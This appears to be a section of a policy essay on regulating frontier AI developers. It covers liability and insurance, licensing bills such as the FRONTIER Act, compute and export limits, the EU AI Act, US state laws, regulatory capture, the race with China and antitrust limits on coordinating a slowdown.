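Hassabis's plan would be more orderly than current practice. The Los Angeles Times reports that Anthropic and OpenAI delayed wide releases under pressure from the Trump administration, and Hassabis said such ad hoc arrangements weren't sustainable. ITPro reports that the White House imposed a temporary export ban on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. So the American government can already hold back a model that its developer wants to sell, although it has no general law for this.

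### Liability and insurance

Amodei wants to keep existing liability law, under which a company pays for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. Obeying AI regulation wouldn't protect the company from a lawsuit. Mowshowitz agrees, but both think liability alone can't ensure safety.

A company held liable for harm can't pay out more than it has. Suppose that a release carries a 1 percent chance of doing $1 trillion of harm, an expected loss to society of $10 billion. A company worth $100 billion expects to lose at most $1 billion, and a startup worth $1 billion at most $10 million. Liability therefore puts the most pressure on the companies with the most to lose, and it may favour reckless entrants with little money. It also puts little pressure on developers who are sure that their AI is safe, because they don't expect to pay anything.

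Compulsory insurance would help with both problems. The insurer would judge the risk and collect the premium before any accident, and a developer that no insurer would cover couldn't enter. But insurers base their prices largely on past losses, and AI has not yet caused the catastrophe that matters most. Insurers also couldn't pay for the worst outcomes, so insurance would suit break-ins like the one at Hugging Face better than a permanent loss of control.

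### Licences

Licensing lets a government decide directly who may compete. *RTFB*, by thezvi, describes a model bill that would create a new federal agency and sort AI systems into four levels of concern. Low-concern systems would face no restrictions, and developers would check medium-concern systems every month for new capabilities. High-concern systems would need a permit, and officials would use a set of criteria to guide an overall judgment on whether to grant it. This could stop a reckless developer before it built anything, but only if officials could recognise that the developer was reckless.

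The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would license the inspectors instead. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the largest developers would have to hire a licensed verification organisation and let it examine their operations and records. The organisation would report to the developer and the Commerce Department every six months on whether the safeguards were adequate. Each developer would choose its own inspector, so a reckless developer could look for the most lenient one, much as banks did with credit-rating agencies before the crash of 2008.

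The bill defines the largest developers as those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending over three years. A broader group, with more than $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending, would have lighter duties. A company that sold nothing, as Safe Superintelligence plans to do for now, would fall outside both groups however much it spent. Anthropic's June proposal avoids this gap. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that it would cover anyone who trains a model with more than $10^{25}$ calculations and has either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion a year in research spending.

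### Limits on computing power and chips

A cap on the computing power used in training is easier to check than most rules, because chips are physical objects and large data centres are hard to hide. It would also reduce the advantage of having the most money. But if developers' efficiency doubled every year, a model trained at the cap in two years would match one trained today with four times the cap. Diario TI reports that Amodei prefers to set the industry's pace by capability thresholds, though he proposes no values for them. Such thresholds would still work as training methods improved, but they would give developers a reason to submit weaker models for testing, as a perplexity limit would.

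Export controls restrict competitors by country. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, although in December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its fairly powerful H200 chip there. Amodei wants stricter limits on chips and chipmaking equipment, a ban on Chinese use of data centres outside China, and action against distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports three bills to this end, the MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security acts.

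These controls hold back careful and reckless Chinese developers alike, and they don't make any developer more careful. They lengthen the American lead, which helps safety only if another rule makes companies use it to slow down.

### What binds an unwilling developer in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act is the strongest law in force written for general-purpose AI models. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on developers of these models. Those with the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover and can order a model withdrawn from the European market. Meta refused in 2025 to sign the voluntary code on how to comply, but the Act still applies to the company.

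If Anthropic's turnover for 2026 is about $50 billion, its maximum fine would be about $1.5 billion, a little more than a week's sales at its third-quarter rate. Losing the European market would hurt far more. But the Act's duties apply only if a developer offers its model in Europe, so a developer could still use an unreleased model at home to build a better one.

American state laws mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers safety disclosures, incident reports and whistleblower protection, according to Fortune (2026). The largest fine is $1 million per violation, about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue. The law makes large developers follow a safety framework they write themselves. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote one document for SB 53 and kept its responsible scaling policy as a separate one "for real".

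New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped that ban. Fortune reports that the governor of Illinois had signed an AI accountability law by August 2026. Amodei counts it among the transparency laws Anthropic supported.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is not legally binding. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with President Trump on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

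| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What a developer risks by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties on general-purpose models | In force and enforceable | A fine of up to 3 percent of turnover, or loss of the EU market |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
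| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed | Action by the state over its duties |
| White House accord | Agreed, voluntary | Bad publicity and Trump's displeasure |
| Amodei's principles, Hassabis's body and the FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Nothing yet |

Congress could also weaken existing rules by preempting, or overriding, state laws. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would combine preemption with federal safety rules, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds that Congress rarely preempts state law without putting a federal rule in its place. Amodei wants the federal rule to be a minimum, so that states could be stricter in most areas.

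Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University quoted by Stanton, expects them to try to regulate AI and Trump to veto their legislation. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks Republicans may cooperate on safety. Some Democrats and their allies want much stricter rules than Amodei does. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligence, the prize developers are racing for.

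Even an agency that already had the authority might be slow. According to a comment on the AI Futures Project blog, writing a federal rule usually takes 12 to 24 months, after which companies can sue and a single judge can suspend it. If progress is twice as fast as it used to be, the rule-writing period alone would see as much development as two to four years at the old rate.

### Would the rules keep out the reckless or the poor?

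Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, calls the proposed reviews a "DMV for AI", comparing them to the American vehicle-licensing offices known for their queues. In Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he predicts "pure regulatory capture", in which an industry controls the rules meant for it. Le Pogam likewise expects companies with large legal teams to write the rules and keep newcomers out. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit.

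A flat compliance cost can have this effect. Take the earlier contest in which two developers that ignore the danger value winning at 100, and a careful third values it at 60 and wins 9 percent of the time. After paying for its effort, the careful developer expects a profit of only 0.5, while each rival expects 20.7. If a safety law costs every competitor 1, the careful developer leaves. Each rival then expects 25 before the compliance cost and 24 after it, which is more than it expected without the law.

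The result reverses if the rule makes developers pay more when their models are more dangerous. If insurance premiums or liability make the two rivals give the harm the same weight as the third developer does, all three value winning at 60 and each wins a third of the time. Each rival's expected profit then falls from 20.7 to 6.7. Reckless incumbents therefore have reason to welcome paperwork and resist rules that depend on how dangerous their models are.

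Size thresholds answer part of the objection, since the rules cost a small startup nothing until it approaches the frontier. They don't help a well-funded newcomer that is careful but has few lawyers. They can also hurt developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026) argues that a rich company can absorb the cost of testing and security but an open-weight publisher mostly can't. This burden is fairer for a dangerous model than for a harmless one that exceeds a computing threshold, because the publisher can't recall a dangerous model after releasing it.

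The rules companies request are some evidence of their motives. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI's proposed framework specifies preemption far more fully than its thresholds, measurements or the organisations that would assess models. Amodei opposes broad preemption and wants companies to remain liable even when they comply. A company interested only in protecting itself would probably ask for the opposite. But a sincere proposal can still protect incumbents, and high barriers alone would exclude poorly funded developers more reliably than reckless ones. A regulator has to judge conduct to keep out reckless developers, and nobody has yet shown that a regulator can do this well for frontier AI.

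### Would national rules hand the lead to China?

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump refused a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". Sacks makes the same argument against testing before release. He says the FAA and the Food and Drug Administration take years to approve new products, and that China would win in the meantime.

The objection is stronger against a repeated wait than against a single delay. If American companies lost three months in every generation and Chinese developers lost no time, a lead of six to twelve months would last two to four generations. If they lost two months, it would last three to six. These are worst cases, because American companies could keep working with older models, and slower progress at the frontier would also slow any Chinese developer that relies on distilling American models.

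In reply, Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with export controls and better protection against theft. On the worst-case figures, these measures would have to slow Chinese developers by two or three months per generation to preserve the lead. Nobody seems to have shown that they would. They also cause diplomatic friction. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accusing Amodei of trying to hold back China's development through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

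National rules can reach some foreign developers. A Chinese company that wants European customers has to obey the AI Act, and Hassabis's tests would eventually apply to anyone releasing a frontier model in the United States. ITPro notes that access to the American market is the only incentive he offers foreign companies to comply. That incentive wouldn't influence a secret state project, the rival that supporters of the race fear most.

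### May competitors agree on a pace?

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic privately agreed to delay their next models, customers would wait longer for better products, and a court could treat the agreement as a cartel. It might do so even if the companies had a good motive. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

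Agreements to go slowly can also do harm. In 1969, American carmakers settled a government lawsuit that accused them of conspiring to delay equipment for reducing exhaust pollution. AI companies could similarly misuse a safety agreement, for example by agreeing to delay an expensive safeguard.

Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support" (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), AI companies would need an antitrust exemption from the US government before they could negotiate a pace of development.

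A compulsory wait or a threshold set by an agency doesn't need an antitrust exemption, because each company would be obeying the law rather than a deal with its rivals. The body Hassabis proposed would have a weaker legal position if it coordinated a slowdown while membership was still voluntary, unless Congress gave it the authority to do so. A company can also delay a model on its own without breaking antitrust law, but then it alone loses ground by waiting.
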